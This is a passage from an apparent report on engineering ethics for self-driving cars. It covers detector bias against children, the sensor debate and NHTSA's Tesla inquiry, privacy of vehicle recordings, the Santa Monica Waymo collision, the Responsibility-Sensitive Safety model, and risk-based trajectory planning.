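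The survey's other finding, that ethics comes up late, is based on small differences. Five of the nine respondents said ethics came up most of the time or always during testing, compared with three for design and one for early development. With so few respondents, two or three different answers could erase the pattern. People who reply to a survey about ethics are also likely to be more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

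### Whether such guidance changes anything

Critics of ethical guidelines argue that they are too abstract to affect what engineers do. The survey comments support this criticism, and Hladikova and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI practitioners reported that guidelines did not change their behaviour. They also concede that their own tool could encourage superficial compliance. For example, a company can tick a box marked "vulnerable road users considered" without making its cars give those people any more space.

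One reply is that engineers don't need separate methods for ethics, because safety engineering already provides them. Safety engineers routinely list hazards, write requirements, trace each one to a test and document the risk that remains. *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) cites safety researcher Nancy Leveson's advice that writing safety requirements is the most effective way to make computer-controlled systems safe. Leveson also lists as a common misconception the belief that testing or simulation can show software to be safe, so the 3,000 passes are evidence about only one requirement. The German regulations support the reply, since their figures for crossing pedestrians and cyclists came from a braking regulation.

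The reply is convincing for collisions, which engineers already know how to count, but weaker for harms that nobody has listed. Borenstein and colleagues give the example of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end crash. Its engineers met the rear-impact standards of the time, but people still died. For self-driving vehicles, Whitmore and colleagues found that researchers had quantified few of the technology's ethical issues other than crash avoidance and vehicle weight. Engineers can handle a cyclist's fear well in a hazard analysis, but their team first has to decide for itself that fear is a harm.

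Abstract guidance can therefore be useful at the start of the procedure, when the team decides who and what to consider, and at the end, when someone accepts a risk on behalf of strangers. For the steps in between, engineers mostly need worked examples, which the survey respondents asked for. Companies could publish their own. A published rule for passing cyclists would reveal few trade secrets, since anyone with a roadside camera can measure how close the cars come.

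## Choosing sensors and data so that all road users are detected

A rule about how much room to leave a cyclist protects only the cyclists that a car detects. Which cyclists it detects depends heavily on the company's early decisions about which sensors to buy and which images to use to train the perception software.

### Why a detector misses some people more often

A camera-based detector learns from street images in which workers have drawn a box around every pedestrian. It performs best on people who resemble the ones in those images. If nearly all of them are adults walking upright in daylight, the detector has few examples of toddlers or people crouching to tie a shoe. The same is true of wheelchair users, who sit lower than standing adults and whose outlines include the wheels of the chair.

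Better training data helps only up to a point, because some people are harder to detect in any image. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so the software has less visual information to use, and darkness reduces it further.

Engineers measure these failures with the miss rate, the share of the people present whom the detector fails to find:

miss rate = people missed ÷ people present

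Researchers usually count a person as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and the hand-drawn one is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured miss rates for eight detectors. The table uses their results for one of them, Cascade R-CNN, with the number of people missed calculated from the published rates.

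| Group | People present | People missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 1,000 | 5.1% |
| Children | 591 | 157 | 26.6% |
| Everyone | 20,115 | 1,157 | 5.8% |

The detector misses more than a quarter of the children, but a team that looked only at the bottom row would report that it finds 94 people in every 100. Children barely affect the average because they make up only 3% of the people in these images. Even if the detector missed every child, the overall miss rate would be only 7.9%.

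### Tests of pedestrian detectors

Early research concentrated on skin tone. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) used a standard medical scale to sort the pedestrians in BDD100K, a large public set of driving images, into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. Detectors detected the darker-skinned group less accurately. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

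In a larger test, Li and colleagues ran four general object detectors and four designed for pedestrians, all popular with researchers, on 8,311 images from European and American streets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers used BDD100K's existing labels for skin tone.

Age made by far the largest difference. On average the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did significantly worse on children. Li and colleagues suggest size as a cause, since both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. The gap remained when they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, so the mix of people in the test doesn't explain it. This doesn't show whether more children in the training images would help.

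Skin tone made almost no difference on average in the latest version of the paper, although earlier versions gave a different result. The detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians. Three of the general detectors showed a significant gap of two to four percentage points, missing light-skinned people more often. Wilson and colleagues had found the opposite on images from the same collection, so a result for one detector is weak evidence about another, and a team has to test the detector it uses.

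Darkness made detection worse for everyone and widened some of the gaps between groups. By day the detectors missed about 17% of both men and women. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The miss rate for children rose to 63.2% at night, but that figure comes from a small sample, since the main set of night images contains only 68 children.

These tests were also fairly easy. The researchers left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, because they couldn't label such people reliably.

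In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested how posture and being partly hidden affect pedestrian detection. They ran eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. The bias against people seen from the side matters most for safety because they are often crossing the road. Hiding a person's lower body raised the miss rate more than hiding the upper body or head, which is a problem on streets lined with parked cars, because the cars can hide pedestrians' lower bodies.

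In the same study, miss rates depended strongly on the minimum confidence score required to count a detection. Raising that minimum from 0 to 0.75 increased Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate from 1.2% to 10.8%, and that of another detector, ALFNet, from 7% to 61%.

### How far the results apply to robotaxis

None of these studies tested the detector in a commercial vehicle, so their percentages don't measure the share of children a robotaxi fails to detect. The researchers used single images, whereas a car takes many each second. A child who is small and badly lit in one image will usually be small and badly lit in the next, so a detector that misses the child once is more likely to miss the child again. A detector that misses a child in 27% of images would therefore miss the child five times in a row more often than the roughly one time in 700 expected if the misses were independent.

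Robotaxi companies also train on their own recordings, and most add lidar and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should matter much less. A child's size still matters because fewer laser pulses land on a smaller body. Some of the software overlaps too. Li and colleagues note that the driving system Apollo uses a detector from the YOLO family. The member of that family they tested, YOLOX, missed 12.6% of adults and 42.5% of children.

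The research therefore gives developers a good list of groups to check, but it can't show how well a particular company's cars detect them. Only the company can measure that, and Martinho and colleagues found nothing about fairness in the company documents they examined.

### What each sensor adds

Cameras are cheap and capture colour, so software can use them to read signs and traffic lights. However, cameras depend on outside light and measure distance only indirectly. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in fog, but it gives only a coarse outline of a person. Lidar records precise shapes even at night, but it has traditionally been expensive and works less well in thick fog or heavy rain.

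Buying a second type of sensor is partly a way of buying redundancy, meaning that one can detect what the other misses. Suppose a camera system misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and a lidar system misses 5 in 100, with unrelated errors. If the car brakes whenever either system detects someone, the share it misses is:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

If the car brakes when either the camera or the lidar detects a pedestrian, it should miss only about 1 pedestrian in 2,000, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both systems. If it brakes only when the two agree, it will have very few false alarms but will miss about 6 pedestrians in 100, which is worse than using the camera alone. So a second sensor can make a car more dangerous if engineers combine the readings badly. The benefit is also smaller in practice than the 1 in 2,000 estimate suggests, because fog can impair cameras and lidar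 at the same time.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and removed ultrasonic sensors in 2022, which left only cameras. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an overview that carries a notice that AI wrote it, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that conflicting sensor readings confuse the software and are more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor. It adds that Tesla built its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but gave it up because it added more noise than useful information. Tesla instead trains its software with recordings from a very large number of customers' cars.

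Most large Chinese carmakers combine several types of sensor and treat lidar as a backup for bad conditions. 试驾备忘录 paraphrases an expert at a lidar manufacturer as saying that such conditions are rare across the industry, but that their rarity does not help a driver who encounters them. The expert has a commercial interest in this argument. Price is becoming less of an objection, as lidar now costs thousands of yuan and cars selling for around 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) have begun to include it.

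According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises American reporting, Musk admitted in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but maintained that no good enough radar was available. If so, the disagreement over radar was partly about what suppliers could deliver in 2021.

The best public evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Since October 2024 it has been investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last investigative step. NHTSA's notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about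 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect that ordinary conditions had impaired its cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to the system that checks for impaired cameras might have affected three of the nine crashes, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had the update. Tesla has also announced a method called "direct photon-counting", which it says eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA is examining six more incidents and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others.

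In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document suggestively titled "Radar Saves Us". It also requested any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla gave up radar, and comparisons between versions of the system, which may prove more useful. The nine crashes can't provide such comparisons, because Full Self-Driving relied on cameras in all of them and nobody has shown that radar would have prevented any. Tesla had until 23 September to hand over the requested material, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

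Also on 2 July, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This offers some reassurance about false alarms, but not about people or vehicles that the cameras miss.

In all nine crashes, a driver was supposed to be watching the road. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no conventional steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Nobody in the Cybercab can respond to a warning by taking over, so the car itself has to detect when its cameras are failing and then slow down or stop.

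More sensors don't guarantee good driving. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, and three of them still drove into a closed construction zone. But for a driverless car that may encounter fog or low sun, the evidence so far favours a second type of sensor, given how far lidar prices have fallen. A company that does not use one ought to publish test results for those conditions or keep its cars out of them.

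### What a development team can do

A team can set a maximum miss rate for each group of road users and refuse to release software that exceeds any of them. Limiting only the gap in miss rates between groups would be a poor substitute, because a detector with a small gap can still miss many people. Among the detectors that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults, at 12.7 percentage points, but it missed half of the children. Cascade R-CNN had a gap of 21.4 points but missed only about a quarter of the children.

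The test also needs enough people from each group. If a detector finds all 20 wheelchair users in a set of images, its true miss rate could still be nearly 14%, at the same 95% confidence as in the cyclist test. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would have to find about 300 in a row. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators can't identify it consistently in images from a car. That is true of many disabilities, but wheelchairs and white canes are often visible, so a team can label them.

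When the data has too few examples of a group, the team can search the fleet's recordings for more, or pay adult volunteers to cross a test track in different light and postures. It can also give errors on that group more weight during training, an approach Wilson and colleagues examined. Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images and creating artificial ones, which is cheap. However, they kept artificial images out of their own tests because these can look unnatural, so the final check should use real images.

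Until detection improves, the car can drive more slowly where it detects people less reliably. Suppose that on a dark street it reliably detects adults at 25 metres but children only at 15. With the half-second reaction and hard braking assumed earlier, it can stop within 25 metres from 56 km/h, but within 15 metres only from 41 km/h. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, a team that tested only with adults would let the car drive at the limit, which is too fast to stop in time for a child. The car can also slow down where something blocks its view, for the same reason.

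Slowing down works only if the software recognizes when its detection has worsened, and Tesla's system failed to do this in the crashes NHTSA reviewed. If engineers can't make the software do this reliably in fog, for example, they can exclude fog from the vehicle's operating conditions. The company then loses fares on foggy days because passengers can't use the service.

### Filming people in public

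Collecting the missing cases means recording more people, including children and disabled people, who haven't agreed to it. Waymo's cars already have up to 29 cameras, as well as microphones, according to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026). Pedestrians can avoid being recorded only by staying off the street. Passengers choose to ride, but Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at MIT, told Neuman that the company probably doesn't fully explain to them how it will use the data.

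Employees may watch some of this video, because training a detector usually requires people to label images. Tesla has employed hundreds of labellers since 2016, first in Africa and later in the United States, according to F&I and Showroom. In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had passed around private recordings from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. Reuters based its report on interviews with nine former employees, according to Fortune (2023). One video apparently showed a naked man approaching a car, and an ex-employee said staff could see into people's garages. Other videos showed crashes and road rage, according to The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023).

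The Reuters report is credible but has limits. Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images* explains that Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees and just over a dozen answered, all anonymously. The reporters never obtained any images and couldn't establish how many people had taken part. Some former employees said the only sharing they had seen was for work. Tesla had a privacy notice and rules throughout, and US senators Markey and Blumenthal asked the company why these had not prevented the sharing.

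Police also seek recordings from self-driving cars. Los Angeles police obtained Waymo video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and leaving the scene, and posted it online to ask the public for help, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. In July 2026, Waymo called the police in San Mateo, California, about two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Neuman reports that the police treated the call as involving a real firearm and made a high-risk stop. They released both teenagers to their parents. Mistaking a toy for a weapon is a false alarm, like braking for a plastic bag, but it can lead to armed officers stopping a child.

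Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before giving police any video, and that it challenges requests that are too broad. This protects passers-by from casual surveillance, but it can leave crimes unsolved. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes a 2023 crash in Chandler, Arizona, in which someone hit a Waymo car and fled. A passenger had photographed the number plate, but police never received the video they repeatedly asked for, and the case went inactive. Missy Cummings, a professor who studies self-driving vehicles, suspects that companies hold back video because it might show their cars braking for no reason, but she offered no evidence. The police could have applied for a warrant, as a detective in the same city did in another hit-and-run, according to Voice Media Group.

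Engineers can limit the privacy harm from recordings before anyone requests them. They can blur faces and number plates, restrict which labellers may open a recording, block copying into chat programs and log every viewing. A pedestrian detector works mostly from the shape of the whole body, so blurring faces probably reduces its accuracy only slightly, but the team should measure the effect for each group of pedestrians. The company can also delete recordings it doesn't need. Deciding how soon to delete them is harder, because investigators need video after a crash. After a collision between a Waymo car and a child, NHTSA asked for everything recorded from 30 seconds before contact. A team could keep such clips under restricted access and delete routine video within days, once it has picked out the few scenes needed to train the detector.

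## Setting speed, distance and rule-following in ordinary traffic

A car that detects everyone around it still has to decide how to drive near them, and nearly all of these decisions are routine. A robotaxi may pass hundreds of parked cars and wait at dozens of crossings in a day, but it will probably never have to choose whom to hit. Each of these routine decisions puts someone at a small risk or delays someone a little. Across a fleet, a slightly wrong speed or distance setting may hurt more people than a bad rule for the rare crashes where the car must choose whom to hit.

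Some routine choices are about courtesy. Suppose a car at 30 km/h approaches a pedestrian who is waiting to cross and has priority. The car can stop in about 6 metres if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, or in about 17 metres if it brakes gently, at 2. The pedestrian is unharmed either way, but if the car brakes late, they cannot tell until the last moment whether it will stop. One specialist interviewed by Suryana and colleagues observed that slowing down can signal to pedestrians that the car is giving way, and wanted cars to avoid any action that looks threatening. The gentler stop delays the passenger by about a second and a half.

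### Driving past a blocked view

The choice is harder when a parked van hides part of the pavement and a child could step out from behind it. The car travels at its original speed *v* for the reaction time *t*, then brakes at the rate *a*:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

If the child might appear 10 metres ahead, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can travel at up to about 30 km/h and still stop within that distance. If it takes a full second to react, the top speed falls to about 23 km/h. The table also shows two other changes to the assumptions, and the time the car would need to travel 500 metres of such a street. At 40 km/h, it would take 45 seconds.

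| Assumption | Highest safe speed | Time for 500 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Child 10 m ahead, 0.5 s reaction, braking at 6 m/s² | 30 km/h | 60 s |
| Same, but 1 s reaction | 23 km/h | 77 s |
| Same as first row, but braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road | 26 km/h | 70 s |
| Same as first row, but child 5 m ahead | 19 km/h | 94 s |

Driving a little too fast has a large effect. At 40 km/h, a car 10 metres from a child covers more than half that distance before it begins to brake, and it hits the child at about 30 km/h.

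A team can measure how quickly its car reacts and how hard it brakes. It should use poor values rather than average ones, since the tyres may be worn, and the reaction time must include the time the software needs to recognise a partly visible child. The team also has to judge where a child might appear, which depends on other people and can't be measured from the car. This judgement should vary with the place. A team can reasonably assume that nobody will step out on a fast road with railings, but it shouldn't assume this on a street beside a school at half past eight in the morning.

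If the team underestimates the risk of a child running out from between parked vehicles, a child may be injured. If it is too cautious, the car's passengers and the drivers behind them lose 15 seconds for every 500 metres driven at 30 km/h instead of 40. The delay is small and spread over many people, while the injury falls on one person who gained nothing from the ride, and people disagree about how to weigh the two. Some precautions cause almost no delay, however. If the car moves a metre further from the parked vehicles, a child running at 3 metres per second needs an extra third of a second to reach its path, which is most of the car's reaction time.

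### The collision near a Santa Monica school

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video from the school and the car to establish what happened. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo car. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

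The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. The company said that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only the reaction to the girl, not whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly.

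The speed was legal because the limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. By Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 before it reached the girl. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Here the reduction was 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. By this rough calculation, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her if she had appeared the same distance ahead. She was moving fast, though, and could have run into the stopped car. Still, driving 2 mph slower before anyone was visible could have mattered as much as reacting quickly afterwards.

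NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Its opening document describes the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB found that she came out of a queue of waiting cars. The difference affects what the car should have predicted, because a line of cars outside a school in the morning is a strong sign that doors will open and children will get out. Engineers have to build that knowledge into the software. The NTSB's preliminary report, released in March, did not yet give a probable cause.

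### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed writing such expectations down as mathematics instead of leaving them to each team. The three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They observed that no car can guarantee to stay out of crashes, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Their goal was therefore that the car should never cause a crash and should make up for reasonable mistakes by other people.

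They based the model on five rules that most drivers would accept:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

They then turned each rule into formulas. The one for following another car gives the smallest safe gap, *d*:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

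Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at rate *B*. The car behind takes time *t* to respond, during which it may even speed up at rate *a*, and then brakes at rate *b*. The safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if that difference is negative.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 25.7 metres to stop and the front car needs 12.1, so the safe gap is about 14 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must start braking within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked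 proof.

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If it can brake at 10 instead of 8, the safe gap grows to 16 metres, and if it could stop instantly, to 26. A team could guard against every possible front car by choosing the largest figure, but other drivers would keep moving into the space, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what every driver may expect of the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model as a duty to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. The boundary between the two depends on what people in a particular place accept.

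The model treats hidden people in the same way. A car must allow for anyone who might be behind an obstacle, unless they would have to behave unreasonably to get in its way. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example of a child behind a parked car, the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out. A car may also drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at a red light, "without worrying about the pedestrian". On residential streets pedestrians have priority, so cars must be more careful around those they can see.

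Under the published assumption, a car in the same position as the Santa Monica car would probably bear no responsibility, provided it braked properly once the girl appeared. But the model allows different limits for different places. If a team assumed that children may run out from any queue of cars near a school, the same mathematics would require a lower speed there.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

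A common objection to RSS is that it is designed to keep a car from being blamed, but people want the car to avoid hurting anyone. Suppose a fleet has twice as many crashes per kilometre as human drivers, equally severe, and other people are at fault in every one. The fleet would satisfy a rule against causing crashes, but everyone near it would be in twice as much danger. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, safety researcher Koopman also argues that a company has less reason to work on avoiding crashes it did not cause if it leaves them out of its statistics.

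In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, replied that human judgement includes avoiding accidents, not merely blame. Under the model, a car with a green light may not drive into another that is blocking the junction. If another driver makes a mistake, the car must steer or brake to avoid a crash when it can do so without causing a separate collision, even if that means breaking a traffic law.

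The reply is right about these cases, and it answers the crude version of the objection. But the duty to escape applies only once a situation has become dangerous. It does not require the car to slow down beforehand for a child it is allowed to ignore under the model, and by the time a child appears from behind an SUV, the outcome depends largely on how fast the car was already going.

Shashua also reported that Mobileye had applied the model to 37 types of crash, which covered 99.4% of 6 million American crashes, and found none where its assignment of blame conflicted with common sense. This is good evidence that the model assigns fault sensibly, but it does not show how many of those crashes a car using it would have avoided. The model may also assign responsibility wrongly when a car departs from the prescribed response in a way that helps other road users, according to *Feasible Action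 Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025).

A team can avoid most of the problem by treating RSS as a minimum. The car never follows more closely than the formula allows, and the team separately tracks every injury, including those that other people cause. If pedestrians keep running into the path of its cars on a certain street, then regardless of who would be legally at fault, the assumption that they won't is wrong for that street.

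### Breaking traffic rules

Following the letter of traffic law does not ensure low risk, as Mobileye acknowledges in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*. It can also leave a car stuck. If a delivery van blocks a lane next to a solid line, a car that never crosses solid lines will wait until the van's driver comes back, with a growing queue behind it. Shashua wrote that the RSS model allows a car to go around a double-parked vehicle.

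Suryana and colleagues asked experts to consider a similar case, the cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. They invited 35 experts, and about half accepted. Each expert completed an online questionnaire while a researcher listened and stepped in only to clarify questions.

The experts explained obeying the law, unlike safety, as a default that other aims could override. One thought that a car that refused to overtake when the other lane was empty would seem "stupid" to human drivers. Another pointed out that British law lets drivers cross solid centre lines to pass a cyclist riding below 10 mph, so the right decision can depend on the country. The paper lists one expert both as a supporter of strict rule-following and among those who saw good reasons to overtake, which suggests that individual experts could also have conflicting views.

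From these answers the researchers derived three guidelines for developers:

1. Always put safety first.
2. Where strict obedience would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, prefer the practical action, provided that safety is fully maintained.
3. Obey the law by default, and allow limited departures from it when it conflicts with something more important.

The condition in the second guideline is the difficult part, because road authorities usually paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough to overtake. The robotaxi that passed a cyclist at 40 km/h needed about 160 metres of clear road, but in the description the experts read, no safe passing zone was visible. An exception for solid lines should therefore require the car to measure how far it can see, as well as check that the lane looks empty, and to wait if it cannot see far enough.

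On many roads, most drivers break the speed limit. One expert wanted cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the posted limit would increase the risk, but to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it. The argument for matching speed is reasonable on a motorway, where a slow car forces others to brake and change lanes, but weak in town. With the reaction time and braking from the first row of the table, a car at 50 km/h can just stop for a pedestrian 23 metres ahead, but a car at 60 km/h hits the same pedestrian at about 36 km/h.

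Tesla copied another habit of human drivers, who often roll through a stop sign when a junction looks empty. Its driver-assistance software did this when it detected nobody nearby, until the company recalled the affected cars in 2022 and removed the function with a software update. The case for an exception was much weaker here than with the blocked lane, since a full stop takes only a few seconds. A full stop also protects people the software has missed, by giving the car a second chance to detect them before it enters the junction. Allowing the car to roll through when it detects nobody removes this protection when the software has missed someone.

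A car can become more assertive without breaking any rules, for example by accepting a smaller gap when it merges. Waymo began to make its cars more assertive in 2025, partly because very timid cars hold up other traffic. NHTSA was already investigating 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations involving Waymo's cars. It closed that 14-month investigation in July 2025, after Waymo had issued two recalls, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, which checks whether an earlier recall was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Few people would defend letting a car break this rule, since American law makes drivers stop for school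 buses to protect children who may be crossing.

A driver who breaks a traffic rule once makes a judgement on the spot and answers for it, but a company that programs an exception decides in advance to break the law thousands of times, on behalf of people who have not agreed to it. The company ought to list each exception and its conditions, and have a regulator approve the list before the cars use it. Suryana and colleagues likewise recommend that policymakers permit some flexibility within regulated bounds. The car can log each use of an exception so that the regulator can check whether the conditions were met.

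### Driving learned from people

A list of exceptions is easy to apply when programmers write the rules, but harder with an end-to-end system. In the simplest version, engineers train the network on sensor recordings to predict what the human driver did next. If most drivers in the recordings rolled through stop signs, the network will probably learn to do the same, and engineers cannot correct this by changing one number in the code.

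Engineers can instead change the examples a network learns from. Suppose they have 1,000 recordings of stop signs. Drivers stopped fully in all 400 where other traffic was crossing, but in only 100 of the 600 where the junction was empty. Deleting the 500 rolling stops leaves only lawful examples, but 80% of them have crossing traffic. The network may learn to stop for the traffic rather than the sign. The engineers would need to add more recordings of careful drivers stopping at empty junctions, or create such scenes in simulation.

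Engineers can also let the system practise in simulation and score what it does, an approach called reinforcement learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a score, or reward, that can depend on the car's speed, its distance from other cars, its progress along the route and the passenger's comfort. The sizes of the rewards and penalties matter because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. If the system loses 1 point for each second of delay and 60 points for crossing a solid line, it will learn to cross whenever it expects to wait more than a minute. Engineers may want that when the car is stuck behind a parked van, but they will not want it to drive dangerously close to a cyclist, however much time that saves.

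Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made safety a separate constraint instead of part of the reward. The learned part proposes a manoeuvre, and a conventional program checks it against written limits, such as the safe following distance, and replaces any manoeuvre that breaks them. Companies may combine learned and other components in different ways. In December 2025, Waymo described a design that uses both fast and slow AI to predict what other road users will do, and explained how its components together produce decisions it calls "demonstrably safe" (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*).

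An outer check puts the rule back into code that engineers and regulators can inspect. But if it uses the same perception software as the network, it will approve a path through a child whom that software has missed, so it is better to give the check its own sensor data. Frequent interventions also make the ride jerky and may surprise the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended their constraints for extreme cases that a well-designed driving policy would seldom reach. A team should therefore count how often the check overrules the network and treat a high count as a sign that the training needs work.

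Whatever methods a team uses, it has to measure the resulting behaviour. It can test every new version on the same large set of scenarios, including stop signs, parked vans and streets near schools, and compare the speeds and gaps with its written requirements. It needs to repeat the whole set even after a small change, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, a network retrained to merge more assertively may also pass parked cars faster.

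## Dividing risk among road users in the planning software

Rules about speed, distance and solid lines leave a car many lawful paths, and each path puts different people at risk. Suppose a self-driving car has a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving 30 centimetres to the right endangers the cyclist more, while moving to the left endangers the car's own passenger more, because a lorry is much heavier than a car. Any planner with a penalty for coming near others trades these risks against each other, usually without anyone having stated how much danger the passenger should accept to protect the cyclist. Companies have a reason to favour the passenger, who is their customer.

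In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) expressed the trade-off in risk among road users as formulas that other people can read and dispute. All three worked at the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger and Lienkamp in automotive engineering and Poszler at its institute for ethics in AI. Their planner calculates the risk to each person from each candidate trajectory, sets aside the trajectories that are too dangerous, and picks the one with the lowest cost from the rest. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) later chose weights for the formulas and tested them in more detail.

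### Estimating the risk to each person

The planner looks two seconds ahead and generates trajectories by combining different sideways positions with different speeds. It repeats the calculation ten times a second, so the car follows only the first tenth of a second of each chosen trajectory.

The planner needs the probability of a collision with each person nearby for every trajectory. A neural network predicts each road user's path from up to two seconds of their past positions, the map, and the movements of others around them. For each point on that path, it also outputs a bell curve showing how far off the prediction might be. The collision probability is the part of the curve that overlaps the space the car would occupy.

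The probability curves cover uncertainty about where people will go, but not errors in detecting them or in steering the car. If the perception software misses a child, the planner therefore divides the risk without counting that child. Geisslinger adds that the curves can spread beyond the road into places a vehicle could not reach, which makes the estimated probabilities too low.

Harm is a number from 0 to 1, and it depends mostly on how much a collision changes a person's speed. When road user A collides with road user B, the change for A is:

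Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,900 kg car at 40 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 18 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg. The square root gives the difference in speed, 22 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 20.9 km/h and the car's by 1.1 km/h.

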